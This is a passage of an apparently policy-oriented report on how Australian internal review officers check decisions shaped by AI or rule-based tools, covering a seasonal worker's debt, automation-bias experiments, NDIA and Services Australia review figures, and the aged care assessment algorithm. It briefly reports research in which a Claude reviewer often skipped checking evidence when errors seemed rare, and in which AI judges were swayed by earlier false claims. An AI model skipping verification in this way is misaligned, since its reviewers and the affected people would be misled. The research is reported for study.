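The ARO needs the income test that applied in each fortnight, because thresholds change. If a tool applied this year's $150 threshold to payments from three years ago, the result could be wrong even if the payslips were complete and accurate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to design systems that can use earlier versions of their rules for backdated decisions. It also advises them to have trained officers who can make a decision by hand and explain it if the system fails. An ARO needs the same skill to check a simple debt without relying on the system that produced it.

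If the fruit picker did owe $325, the ARO would also have to consider any discretion the law allowed, such as a power to waive the debt. His payslips would be little help in deciding whether to use it. National Legal Aid describes a woman who owed Centrelink more than $80,000. She had schizophrenia, limited literacy and numeracy, and four children in her care. Her lawyers prepared a detailed statement of her circumstances and her genuine attempts to follow the rules, and the tribunal waived the debt within eight days of a short hearing. National Legal Aid doesn't mention AI in her case, but an ARO who saw only an AI summary of her income would have missed the facts her lawyers presented.

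A computer can still help a decision maker exercise discretion by listing the factors to consider or linking to the relevant guidance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman supports both uses, but leaves the decision maker to judge how much weight each factor deserves. The ARO should check whether the list omits anything important, and write down the reasons for exercising the discretion or declining to.

The ARO should set aside the decision that the fruit picker owes $6,800 and replace it with a decision that he owes nothing. The agency should return any money it has already collected. The ARO should also report the fault to whoever is responsible for the tool, since other seasonal workers may have similar debts.

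Changing the decision may not repair all the damage. Suppose the agency had cancelled the fruit picker's payment because of the tool's error, and he had then stopped sending his fortnightly reports. According to the Department of Social Services, social security law allows the ARO to treat the missing reports as sent if the ARO is satisfied that he would otherwise have kept reporting.

### What the reasons should contain

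The ARO must give the fruit picker written notice of the decision. The Department of Social Services explains that the notice must state the effect of the decision, the reasons for it, the findings on important questions of fact and the evidence for those findings. The notice must also set out his right to go to the tribunal.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests similar contents for letters about decisions involving automation, along with an explanation of why the decision is better than the alternatives. The letter should also show that the decision maker had the power to decide and used the right legal test. A printout of the system's result is not enough. The Ombudsman accepts that a letter may leave out a complex calculation if the person can get it on request. But for a debt, enclosing the fortnightly figures is usually better, because the person may be the only one who can spot an error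 in them.

Reasons also have to be readable. Basic Rights Queensland told the Administrative Review Council that ARO decision letters were often dense and confusing. Minogue quotes a judge who said that good reasons should allow a person to say, "Even though I may not agree with it, I now understand why". The person can then decide whether the reviewer made a mistake worth challenging. The Administrative Review Council (2025) updated its guide to statements of reasons in August 2025 to reflect newer legislation and court decisions.

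Neither the statutory contents nor the Ombudsman's list specifically requires the ARO to mention AI. But if an AI tool's output was part of the evidence, the ARO would find it hard to explain the decision properly without mentioning it. The reasons should state what the tool produced, whether the ARO accepted it, and why. This matters just as much when the ARO upholds a debt, because a statement such as "I have verified the system's calculation" doesn't show whether anyone looked at the payslips.

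### Whether the reviewer may use AI

In 2001, writing about rule-based systems rather than AI, Minogue asked what a review adds if the reviewer follows the same steps in the same program as the first officer. Minogue suggested it might add more than expected, because the program would take care of simple errors and leave the reviewer free to concentrate on the substance. At the Department of Veterans' Affairs, reviewers had access to the system that processed compensation claims, but appeared to rely on it less than the first decision makers did.

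Minogue's suggestion works for a program that reliably applies a known rule, because the ARO can leave the arithmetic to the program and concentrate on checking the figures entered. It works less well for an AI tool that reads the evidence and produces those figures, because the ARO still has to read the payslips to find out whether a second run of the tool got them right.

There are good reasons to let AROs use AI for some of the work. National Legal Aid reports two recent matters in which people waited four to five years for an ARO's decision. An AI tool could search a long file for payslips, put them in date order, or find a bank deposit the ARO had missed. It could also rewrite dense reasons in plain English. These benefits matter to people waiting for money, and an ARO can check the tool's output against the documents.

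There is a much weaker argument for letting AI judge whether the fruit picker is telling the truth, recommend an outcome or exercise a discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) says the risks of automation increase with the amount of human thought a decision requires. Its examples include deciding whether someone has made reasonable efforts or is a fit and proper person. This advice is for officials preparing legislation, but the same risks arise when an ARO hands the judgment to a tool.

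A person whose review consists of a second AI recommendation and an officer's signature has arguably lost the fresh consideration that internal review should provide. Until there is a specific rule, an ARO should use AI only if:

- the agency has approved the tool for internal reviews and for the personal information in the file
- the tool does not share an underlying model with the one that influenced the original decision, if the ARO is using it to check a disputed point
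- the ARO reads the source documents on every disputed fact and reaches a view before seeing any AI analysis of it
- the ARO decides the case before asking AI to help with the wording of the reasons, and then checks every sentence
- the file contains the ARO's instructions to the tool and its unedited output
- the reasons tell the person how the ARO used it.

The condition about underlying models is easy to overlook, because two products with different names can run on the same model. Even different models can make the same mistake if someone gives them the same incomplete summary. The ARO should therefore give any tool the original documents and never treat agreement between two tools as proof that a debt is correct.

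### Checklist and model reasons

Before signing a decision, an ARO should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Am I independent of the first officer and of the people who chose, built or set up the AI tool?
2. Have I written down the question that the law asks, and checked whether the tool answered it?
3. Have I told the person what the tool produced and given them a fair chance to respond?
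4. Have I read the original evidence on every disputed fact?
5. Have I looked for evidence that the tool never received or had no way to record?
6. If I couldn't check an output myself, did I get help from a suitable specialist?
7. Have I applied the law for the right dates and worked through the calculation?
8. Have I considered any discretion in light of this person's circumstances?
9. Would I make the same decision if I had never seen the tool's recommendation?
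10. Do my reasons explain the evidence, the AI's part, my own use of AI and the person's further review rights?

In the fruit picker's case, the main part of the ARO's letter might read:

> I have set aside the decision that you owe $6,800. You do not owe us any money for this period, and we will return anything you have already repaid. An AI tool took your yearly earnings of $26,000 from your records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and recommended a debt. An officer accepted the recommendation. The yearly total was right, but your payment depends on what you earned in each fortnight. You told me that you worked only during the harvest. Your payslips show that you earned $2,600 in each of ten fortnights, which adds up to the full $26,000, and your bank statements show the same payments. You were not receiving JobSeeker Payment in any of those fortnights. I find that you earned nothing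 in the 16 fortnights when we paid you JobSeeker Payment. Under the income test, your payment goes down only if you earn more than $150 in a fortnight, so we paid you the right amount. I have enclosed a table of your earnings and payments for each fortnight. I gave no weight to the tool's recommendation, because it was based on equal earnings in every fortnight. I read the payslips and bank statements myself and did not use AI to make this decision or write this letter. If you disagree with my decision, you can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal for a free review. The enclosed sheet explains how.

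## How well a second officer catches a system's errors

The authorised review officer (ARO) in the fruit picker's case found the mistake by reading the payslips. A more senior officer may well notice what the first officer missed, but may also trust the system's output for the same reasons the first did.

In 2022, Ben Green, an American researcher, surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them. He also thought that the promise of a human check made it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He proposed making agencies produce evidence that oversight would work before they used an algorithm. Green was mainly concerned with officers who work alongside an algorithm, whereas an ARO who decides a case afresh has more time and more information.

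Governments still make the promise Green criticised. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for a decision-support tool called Avola. The entry says that a caseworker always makes the final decision. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel compelled to accept output that looks objective, and their managers may also see it as objective. The paper analyses how the arrangement could fail but doesn't count actual failures, so experiments in which researchers know the right answer are better evidence.

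### Experiments with wrong advice

The clearest evidence on seniority comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms, each with a suggested rating said to come from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.

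When the advice was wrong, the experienced group did more than twice as well. They still got most of those cases wrong, even though they were specialists doing familiar work. If AROs are similar, a senior officer will catch more errors than a junior one but still miss many.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in a pathology experiment. Medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, both on their own and with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned their earlier answer and sided with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct answer in the other 38, or about 7 per cent of the 560. The researchers had to discard some data and so relied on simple counts, but the 38 cases are still worrying because the experts had already judged those samples correctly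 on their own.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Both groups received advice, some of it wrong, from an AI decision-support system. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' training and experience seem to have protected them against bad advice without making them any readier to accept good advice. An ARO could also reject correct advice, for example by dismissing an accurate payroll match because a computer had made it.

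The results probably vary so much because the tasks differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and four without such evidence. Many of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their own job, the evidence was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging because AROs are more like those experts than like online workers. However, the radiologists were also doing their own job.

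None of these three experiments tested internal review. Each participant was checking a machine, whereas an ARO is also checking a colleague. An ARO can also phone the applicant and ask for more documents, which should make errors easier to find. The West Point experiment measured how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed something the AI had omitted, such as a payslip left out of a summary.

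### Why a reviewer misses the mistake

A reviewer who sees an answer first tends to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the fruit picker's file opens with a recommended debt of $6,800, an ARO might question one fortnight's figure, reduce the debt to $6,400 and consider the review thorough, without asking whether the fruit picker owed anything.

A second officer's attention is also limited. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. An ARO with 40 pages of evidence and a finished answer can easily save effort by relying on the answer instead of checking all the evidence. Language models add to this temptation because their fluent explanations make their answers seem more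 credible.

An officer can defer to another person's mistake as well as a machine's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label. Other studies disagree about whether the source matters. An ARO receives advice from both sources at once, because an officer has signed the tool's recommendation. The ARO may take the signature to mean that somebody read the payslips, but the first officer may have signed quickly because the fruit picker could always ask for a review.

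Time pressure could make reviewers' errors larger even if it doesn't make them more common. In the pathology experiment, experts gave up correct answers about 7 per cent of the time with or without a time limit, but their errors seemed to be larger when they had to hurry. In a debt case, a larger error means the debt is wrong by more money. The NDIA had 11,955 internal reviews open on 31 December 2025, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. About 42 per cent of them were past the agency's 60-day target, and 2,366 had been open for 90 days or more. This backlog shows how much pressure reviewers could be under, though it doesn't prove that anyone rushed.

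Loss of skill may be the slowest problem to appear. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent research in which people who received fluent AI help felt that they understood the material well but learned the least. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions similar concerns about "cognitive surrender" among students who use language models for assignments. Neither source measured skill loss in review officers, but agencies promote AROs from among former original decision-makers. An officer who has only ever read AI summaries may never learn that farm workers are often paid in bursts. In ten years, that officer may be the senior person reviewing a fruit picker's debt.

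### When both officers read the same summary

A second check is most valuable when the second officer doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The chance that an error gets past both is the chance that the first officer misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses an error *that the first has already missed*.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and each officer misses one error in five. If the officers' mistakes are unrelated, the first leaves 200 errors and the second leaves 40:

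- 1,000 × 0.20 = 200
- 200 × 0.20 = 40.

If the first officer missed those 200 errors because an AI summary left out a payslip, and the second officer reads only the same summary, the second officer cannot see what is missing. All 200 errors remain, even though the agency has paid for a second check.

Most real cases will fall between these extremes. Some files are difficult for everyone, so two officers' mistakes are never completely unrelated. Officers who haven't read the same summary can also make the same error if they apply the same incorrect policy. This happened under Robodebt, which involved no AI.

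There seems to be no published experiment in which two officers worked from the same AI summary. The nearest evidence concerns AI systems that judge other systems' work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening could change such a judge's verdict, even when the judge could inspect the underlying evidence. People may behave differently, but this result is a reason to doubt that access to the payslips is enough for an ARO to catch an error after reading someone else's conclusion.

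### Evidence that checking works

Checking can work well when the reviewer can easily compare the AI's answer with a document. The experiment closest to an ARO's work is in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. Participants reviewed debt cases, checking requirements such as the balance owed and the date of the last payment. Some worked alone and others used an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents.

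People who used the assistant made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance, 47 per cent fewer about the last payment and the time limit for suing, and 48 per cent fewer about the debtor's address. They were also 24 to 34 per cent faster, although the time saved was not statistically significant for two of the requirements. The comparison was with people working alone, so it shows that a good assistant improves human review, but not how often the participants would have caught a serious mistake by the assistant.

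The citations may have been important. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce this over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. An ARO can check "Payslip 7 shows $2,600 for harvest work" in a few seconds. Checking "The customer's income pattern indicates under-reporting" takes as long as doing the whole case, so a busy officer is more likely to accept it.

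People can also improve on an algorithm when it treats some groups too harshly. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which American child protection workers used an algorithm's risk scores. The workers and the algorithm each corrected a fault in the other. The algorithm made workers less inclined to investigate Black children, particularly those with low scores, and the workers prevented some of the additional scrutiny of Hispanic children that the algorithm would have caused on its own. These results concern differences between groups, so they don't establish that either the workers or the algorithm reached the right answer about a particular child.

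Accountability seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the design of the software and how accountable people are for their decisions. An ARO has to write reasons that a tribunal may later read, which is an incentive to be careful that most experimental participants don't have.

### Testing the remedies

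**Deciding before seeing the AI output** has the best evidence. Studies with people have found that it reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But it has limits, because in 38 assessments the pathology experts reached the right answer and then gave it up. An ARO should therefore write down a view of the debt before opening the recommendation, and then justify any change by citing a specific document, not just a belief that the tool is probably right.

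Hiding the AI output permanently would go too far, because the tool may have found a bank deposit that the ARO overlooked. The pathologists also corrected 29 mistakes after seeing the advice. *Grounded but Not Immune* reports a similar trade-off, in which measures that kept AI judges from being swayed by earlier claims could also remove helpful corrections.

**Sampling** means choosing some decisions at random, including undisputed ones, and having another officer decide them again without seeing the first result or any AI output. It mainly measures errors, and prevents them only if the agency acts on what it learns. Services Australia already does something similar when it checks customers' circumstances in its payment accuracy reviews. No published trial seems to have tested whether blind sampling makes reviewers of AI-influenced decisions more accurate.

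**Rotation** has even less evidence behind it. Moving officers between teams might stop them from growing used to one tool and separate reviewers from the colleagues whose work they check. It could also give the fruit picker's case to someone who knows little about seasonal work. The inexperienced radiologists did far worse than the experienced ones when the advice was wrong, so an agency should rotate officers among types of case they already know. Rotation doesn't solve the problem of a shared summary, since the new officer will read it too.

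**Planted test cases** are invented files with a known mistake in the AI output. They could help because people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for one. The best recent evidence for this comes from an AI reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model was told how common errors were, then checked AI-written drafts against company financial statements. It could look up one line of a statement at a time. In 96 per cent of the reviews, it either looked up nothing or made all nine lookups. It switched from no lookups to all nine at a stated error rate somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent, near the point at which the costs in its instructions made checking worthwhile. In a related test, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up the line that exposed the mistake, so its failures came from not looking up that line.

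If officers behave in a similar way, planted cases could keep them looking for errors. An agency whose tool is wrong in 2 of every 100 files could add 3 planted files with errors to each 100, which would raise the rate to 5 in 103, or 4.9 per cent. Officers may have a quite different switching point, or none, and nobody appears to have tested this with review officers. The planted files should involve invented people, so that no real applicant receives a wrong decision or waits longer because of the test. It would be fair to tell officers that some files are tests, but not which ones.

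An agency can also use planted cases to estimate how often authorised review officers catch a particular kind of error, for example if they find the mistake in 30 of 50 test files. Neither of Australia's two largest sources of data on internal review contains such an estimate.

### Review outcomes at the two agencies

The NDIA's *NDIS Quarterly Report* (2026) for June 2026 gives the most detailed results. The agency closed 11,886 internal reviews that quarter. It upheld 8,832 decisions, changed 3,047 and recorded no outcome for the other 7.

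| Quarter ending | Reviews closed | Decisions changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 6,599 | 2,412 | 37% |
| December 2024 | 8,430 | 2,124 | 25% |
| June 2025 | 8,893 | 2,021 | 23% |
| December 2025 | 8,722 | 2,543 | 29% |
| March 2026 | 10,941 | 3,178 | 29% |
| June 2026 | 11,886 | 3,047 | 26% |

Over the year to June 2026, the agency changed 10,985 of 41,121 decisions, or 27 per cent. It says changes typically happen because someone provides new evidence that the original decision maker did not have. If so, most of these changes happened because applicants sent in something new, such as a therapist's report, rather than because a second officer spotted a first officer's mistake. Considering new evidence is a real benefit of internal review, but it makes the 27 per cent figure a poor guide to whether reviewers catch a system's errors when nobody points them out.

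Services Australia does not publish the outcomes of reviews by authorised review officers (AROs), so the nearest figures are for cases that went on to the tribunal. Services Australia's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) records 4,071 social security applications for first review and 1,424 changed decisions, a ratio of 35 per cent. That was up from 23 per cent in 2020–21 but below the 2023–24 peak. The annual report counts withdrawn and dismissed applications as unchanged, so the tribunal changed a higher share of the cases it decided.

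Payment accuracy reviews in the same annual report were much more reassuring, finding 99 per cent "administrative correctness" against a target of at least 95 per cent. Both figures can be right, because the reviews examine payments at a point in time, while the tribunal hears from people who have challenged a decision twice. An agency could pay nearly everyone correctly and still make many mistakes in the small number of disputed cases.

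The lack of ARO data has affected the former tribunal as well as researchers. According to the Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper*, the tribunal reported difficulty predicting trends and planning its work, partly because it could get only limited data through Services Australia.

### Why the change rate can't settle the question

A low change rate may mean that the original decisions were good or that the reviewers were poor at finding errors. In an invented example, two agencies each review 1,000 decisions, and neither changes a correct decision by mistake.

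| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among those reviewed | 100 | 300 |
| Share of errors the reviewers catch | 90% | 30% |
| Decisions changed | 90 | 90 |
| Errors left in place | 10 | 210 |

Both agencies would report a change rate of 9 per cent, although Agency B leaves 21 times as many people with a wrong decision. A third explanation is possible in some schemes, including aged care, where a reviewer may be unable to change a system's result.

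A high rate is just as hard to interpret. The NDIA's rate fell from 37 to 23 per cent between June 2024 and June 2025, which could reflect better original decisions, stricter reviewers, or more requests from people with weak cases. The number of closed reviews rose by a third over the same period, so the mix of cases may well have changed.

More data about people who ask for review would not solve this, because they are more likely than others to have noticed a problem, kept their documents or found someone to help them. A person whose payslip was left out of an AI summary has little reason to ask for review if they never learned that the agency used one, so the data will miss many of the errors that are hardest to see.

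Applicants also help reviewers find mistakes. The fruit picker told the ARO that he worked only during the harvest, which pointed to the error. Even if AROs found every mistake that applicants mentioned, the agency would not know how many they missed when applicants said nothing. It would need the blind sample to estimate how many decisions are wrong overall, and the planted cases to estimate how many errors AROs catch unaided. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the agency should model them on faults that its tools have produced.

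No Australian agency appears to publish internal review outcomes separately for decisions that AI influenced. The NDIA reports how many closed reviews confirmed or changed a decision, but those figures don't show whether software played a part. Its June 2026 results also predate the new power to automate discretionary decisions, so they are only a rough baseline for later results. Reporting "automated" cases separately would not isolate AI's influence, because most government automation follows fixed rules. For each review, an agency would have to record whether AI influenced the original decision, whether the ARO read the source documents, and whether a change came from new evidence or from an error already visible in the file.

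## When the reviewer is bound by the system's result

Internal reviewers of home care decisions for older Australians can read all the evidence, conclude that a computer's result does not suit the person, and still have no power to replace it. The result comes from the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which places people in funding levels under Support at Home, the Commonwealth program that pays for help such as nursing, showering and cleaning. The IAT is rule-based, although some of its critics call it AI. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes a "rules-based algorithm".

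A difference of one level can change a person's annual funding by thousands of dollars. Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from a commercial care website, lists eight ongoing levels. From November 2025, annual funding ranged from $10,731 at level 1 to about $78,106 at level 8, and moving from level 3 to level 4 added about $7,731.

### From the assessor's questions to a funding level

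An assessor visits or phones the older person and asks about health, mobility and daily life. The assessor may also use some of the 11 clinical tests built into the IAT, such as those for memory, depression and continence. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that assessing someone with complex needs can take up to three hours and assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone.

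The algorithm then applies the Aged Care Rules 2025 to the recorded answers. Internal papers released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), describe three layers:

1. what the person can and can't do
2. how well existing help already meets those needs
3. "compounding factors", which make the person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

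The Rules spell out the first two layers. The third uses regression equations, formulas that weigh several factors together, and the program applies the same equations to everyone until officials change them. The Rules don't contain these equations, so a reviewer who has only the Rules can't work out a level by hand the way an authorised review officer could work out the fruit picker's debt.

Assessors can also type notes in free-text boxes. The algorithm ignores these, although assessors use them to write the person's support plan.

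Finally, a second officer, the assessment delegate, signs the decision. Senator David Pocock asked officials what the delegate was for if they couldn't change the result. An official replied that the delegate was a "check and balance" who confirmed that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. The delegate has the legal power to decide the level, but in practice can only query the assessor's answers.

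The person must receive written notice within 14 days. Under the Aged Care Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), a notice approving access to care must include reasons. The Act requires a classification notice to state the level, when it takes effect and how to ask for a reconsideration, but not the reasons for choosing that level.

### How assessors lost the override

An override is a person's power to replace a system's result. Assessors had this power in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people. According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the department promised in early guidance to keep the override.

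Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided through the 2024–25 budget process to remove the override. Assessors seem to have received the detail very late. The department planned to release its revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new Act and Support at Home began. In its talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department said that anyone recommending ongoing home support now had to accept the IAT's level.

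Assessors can still use the override button to recommend short-term restorative care, end-of-life care, transition care after hospital, or residential care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department also ruled out an exception for First Nations people, and advised assessors to use culturally appropriate tests instead. The software prompts assessors for a reason whenever they override a result, and the department said it would monitor how organisations used the function.

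The department told assessors that the change followed "clear legal guidance". The department reads section 81-10 of the Rules as not allowing an ongoing level different from the IAT's. That may be right, but the government wrote the Rules, so the legal guidance explains why officers must follow the result but not why the government wanted them to.

### What an internal reviewer can change

Section 78 of the Act requires the System Governor (the Secretary of the department) to follow the criteria, methods and procedures in the Rules when setting a person's level. According to a note to section 75, reconsidering a classification decision involves a new classification assessment.

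Read together, these provisions let an internal reviewer change the level only by changing the recorded answers. For example, if new evidence shows that someone can't shower alone, the reviewer can correct that answer and apply the Rules again.

The Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) should be in the same position. It could find different facts about a person's needs but could not ignore the Rules because it disliked the outcome.

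Strictly, the reviewer is bound by the Rules, not by the software, and should follow the Rules if a programming fault makes the IAT depart from them. Such a departure is hard to check for because the Act lets the Rules name a scientific population study, from which the System Governor derives a method for deciding when compounding factors are significant. A reviewer would need that method to know whether the software had applied it correctly. It is also unclear whether the ART would have to accept the method or could consider whether it properly followed from the study.

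The aged care system differs from Robodebt, although Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the two. Both are rule-based, but Robodebt's averaging conflicted with social security law, so a reviewer who applied that law correctly would have set the debt aside. In aged care, correctly applying the law will usually lead a reviewer to the same level as the software.

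### When every answer is right

Suppose an 83-year-old woman needs help to shower, dress and get out of bed, and her husband provides it every day. She is incontinent and often low in mood. The assessor records all of this accurately.

The real equations are more complicated, but an invented version shows what can happen. The teacher's abilities put her at level 3 or 4. Because her husband meets her daily needs, the second layer places her at level 3. In the third layer, incontinence adds 0.3 and low mood adds 0.2, for a total of 0.5. The formula raises a person's level only at 0.6 or more, so she stays at level 3.

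The assessor thinks the woman needs level 4, because her husband is 86 and has twice hurt his back lifting her. The form has no question about the carer's safety, so the assessor types this in a free-text box, which doesn't affect the level.

An internal reviewer can phone the couple, read the doctor's letter about the husband's back and agree with the assessor, but still has to leave the wife at level 3. But if hospital records showed that she had fallen twice and the assessor had recorded no falls, the reviewer could correct the answer. If falls added 0.2, her total would be 0.7 and she would move to level 4. Her needs may be equally serious in both cases, but the reviewer can raise her level only when the mistake is in the answers.

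The reviewer should at least explain this clearly. In the first version, the reasons might read:

> I agree with the answers your assessor recorded, and I agree that level 3 does not account for the risk to your husband when he lifts you. The Aged Care Rules set your level from the recorded answers, and the form has no question about that risk. I have no power to choose a different level, so yours has not changed. I have told the department about this gap. If your husband can no longer help you every day, I suggest you ask for a new assessment, because that would change one of the answers.

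A binding result also gives an assessor a reason to answer inaccurately if they believe the teacher needs level 4 and know that one more "yes" would produce it. If some assessors do this and others don't, two people with the same needs will again receive different funding, and the department's data will be less accurate.

Several routes allow someone to correct an answer, but none yet lets an officer choose a different level.

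| Problem | Available route | Can the level change? |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate finds a mistake before signing | Since June 2026, the delegate can return the assessment to the assessor once | Yes, if the corrected answers lead to another level |
| Someone finds a mistake after the decision | The delegate requests a correction within 42 days | Yes, on the same condition |
| The person disputes the decision | The person requests internal review in writing within 28 days | Yes, on the same condition |
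| The person's needs have changed | The person applies for a new assessment | Yes, on the same condition |
| Every answer is right but the level seems wrong | None yet | No |

### What the review figures show

At a Senate hearing held by early April 2026, the department reported about 800 requests for internal review since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13 per cent. The requests concerned decisions by assessment organisations generally, so some may not have been about the funding level.

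Officials later reported 989 requests in the first five months, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* (2026), a statement by David Batt MP, an opposition politician who wants to restore the override. There were 170 under the old system in all of 2024–25, so the monthly average rose from about 14 to about 198. Far more people were unhappy enough to object, but a new program, wide publicity and a larger number of assessments could each account for some of the increase.

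By early June, the department had finalised 606 of the 989, as Liao reports.

| Result | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 | 11% |

The change rate depends heavily on which requests are counted. It was 22 per cent among all finalised requests, but 59 per cent among the 224 that ended with a reviewer affirming or changing the decision. Even if reviewers affirmed the decision in all 65 unexplained cases, the rate would be 46 per cent. The earlier figure of 13 per cent may have looked low partly because it also included withdrawn and invalid requests.

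Reviewers therefore changed a large share of the decisions they examined. Since they can't choose a different level themselves, most of the changes to funding levels presumably came from corrected answers or new evidence. The published numbers don't show how many people ended up with more funding, and a fresh assessment could produce a lower level.

These figures don't measure how often the algorithm gives an unsuitable result when the answers are right. The retired teacher would count among the 92 people whose decisions were affirmed, as if the review had found nothing wrong. If her adviser told her the reviewer couldn't help and she withdrew, she would be among the 215.

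For the same reason, a low number of requests is weak evidence that the IAT works well. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said in *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) that assessors had completed 260,000 assessments between September and March and that only half a percent of people had sought review. That would be about 1,300 people. Others may have been too ill to object, missed the 28-day limit or learned that a reviewer could not change the level.

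### The case for uniform rules

The government's main argument is that human discretion led to unequal treatment. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate inquiry that people with similar clinical needs had received very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of packages at level 4, then the highest level, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Differences in health could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

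Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds under the old program as a sign that some people had been given more than they needed. That evidence is less clear, because people also leave money unspent when they can't find a worker to provide the care.

Rae said uniform rules had also made assessments faster. Waits had reached ten months at their worst, and the median was now under a month. The ANAO reported that in October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Because Rae gave a median and the ANAO an average, the figures don't show how much waits fell after November. The government had also awarded $1.5 billion in new assessment contracts in December 2024, which may have shortened waits.

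The argument about speed is weaker than the argument about consistency. Assessors still spend most of their time visiting people and recording their answers. Allowing an override in a few hundred unusual cases would not slow down the other assessments much.

Rae went further in July 2026, saying that restoring the override would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and make people wait about five months longer. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, called these claims unsubstantiated. The cost estimate also fits poorly with Rae's statement that the tool fails only a small number of people. An override could cost billions only if assessors used it very often or for very large increases. That might happen because assessors were too generous or because the IAT gives many people too little, and the estimate doesn't show which.

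### Objections from assessors, providers and advocates

Assessors told a trade publication in April 2026 that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement (Aged Care Insite, *Integrated Assessment Tool*). Providers also object. The manager of Flexi Care, a Queensland home care provider, wrote that 37 per cent of its requests for higher levels of care had failed, with assessments recommending lower levels instead (The Weekly SOURCE, 2026). Virtually none had failed before November 2025. These are one provider's numbers, and they don't show how many of the clients should have received more care. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results.

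Another critique, in Aged Care Insite, questions the IAT's design, arguing that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. But errors can also partly cancel out, so only a study of the whole tool could show the overall effect. The critique points out that nobody has studied how well these assessments predict the services people later need.

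Politicians have said the department never trialled the algorithm, while the department points to more than 22,000 assessments in 2023. The department used those assessments to collect answers for building a classification system. The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the data and considered mainly whether they were fit for a system that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. It did not examine whether the system would be good enough to operate without a human decision maker. Taylor Fry said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected anyone's funding.

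Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for taking them. In the first half of the trial, assessors rarely used the memory tests, including one designed for Indigenous people. A tool can be fair to most people but unreliable for those whose conditions rarely appeared in its data.

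In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), two commissioners warned that patterns in data can produce unequal results even when a system doesn't use age or other protected characteristics. They were also concerned about whether review works when people's circumstances change.

The strongest evidence of a gap in the rules came from people with motor neurone disease, who can lose the ability to move, speak and swallow within months. MND Australia described the system as "not just flawed" in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). The government gave people with the disease a priority pathway on 3 June 2026, after the IAT had repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent their cases were. The pathway helps them get care sooner, but people with other fast-moving illnesses would need another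 change to the rules, or an officer with power to depart from them.

### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the minister's promise

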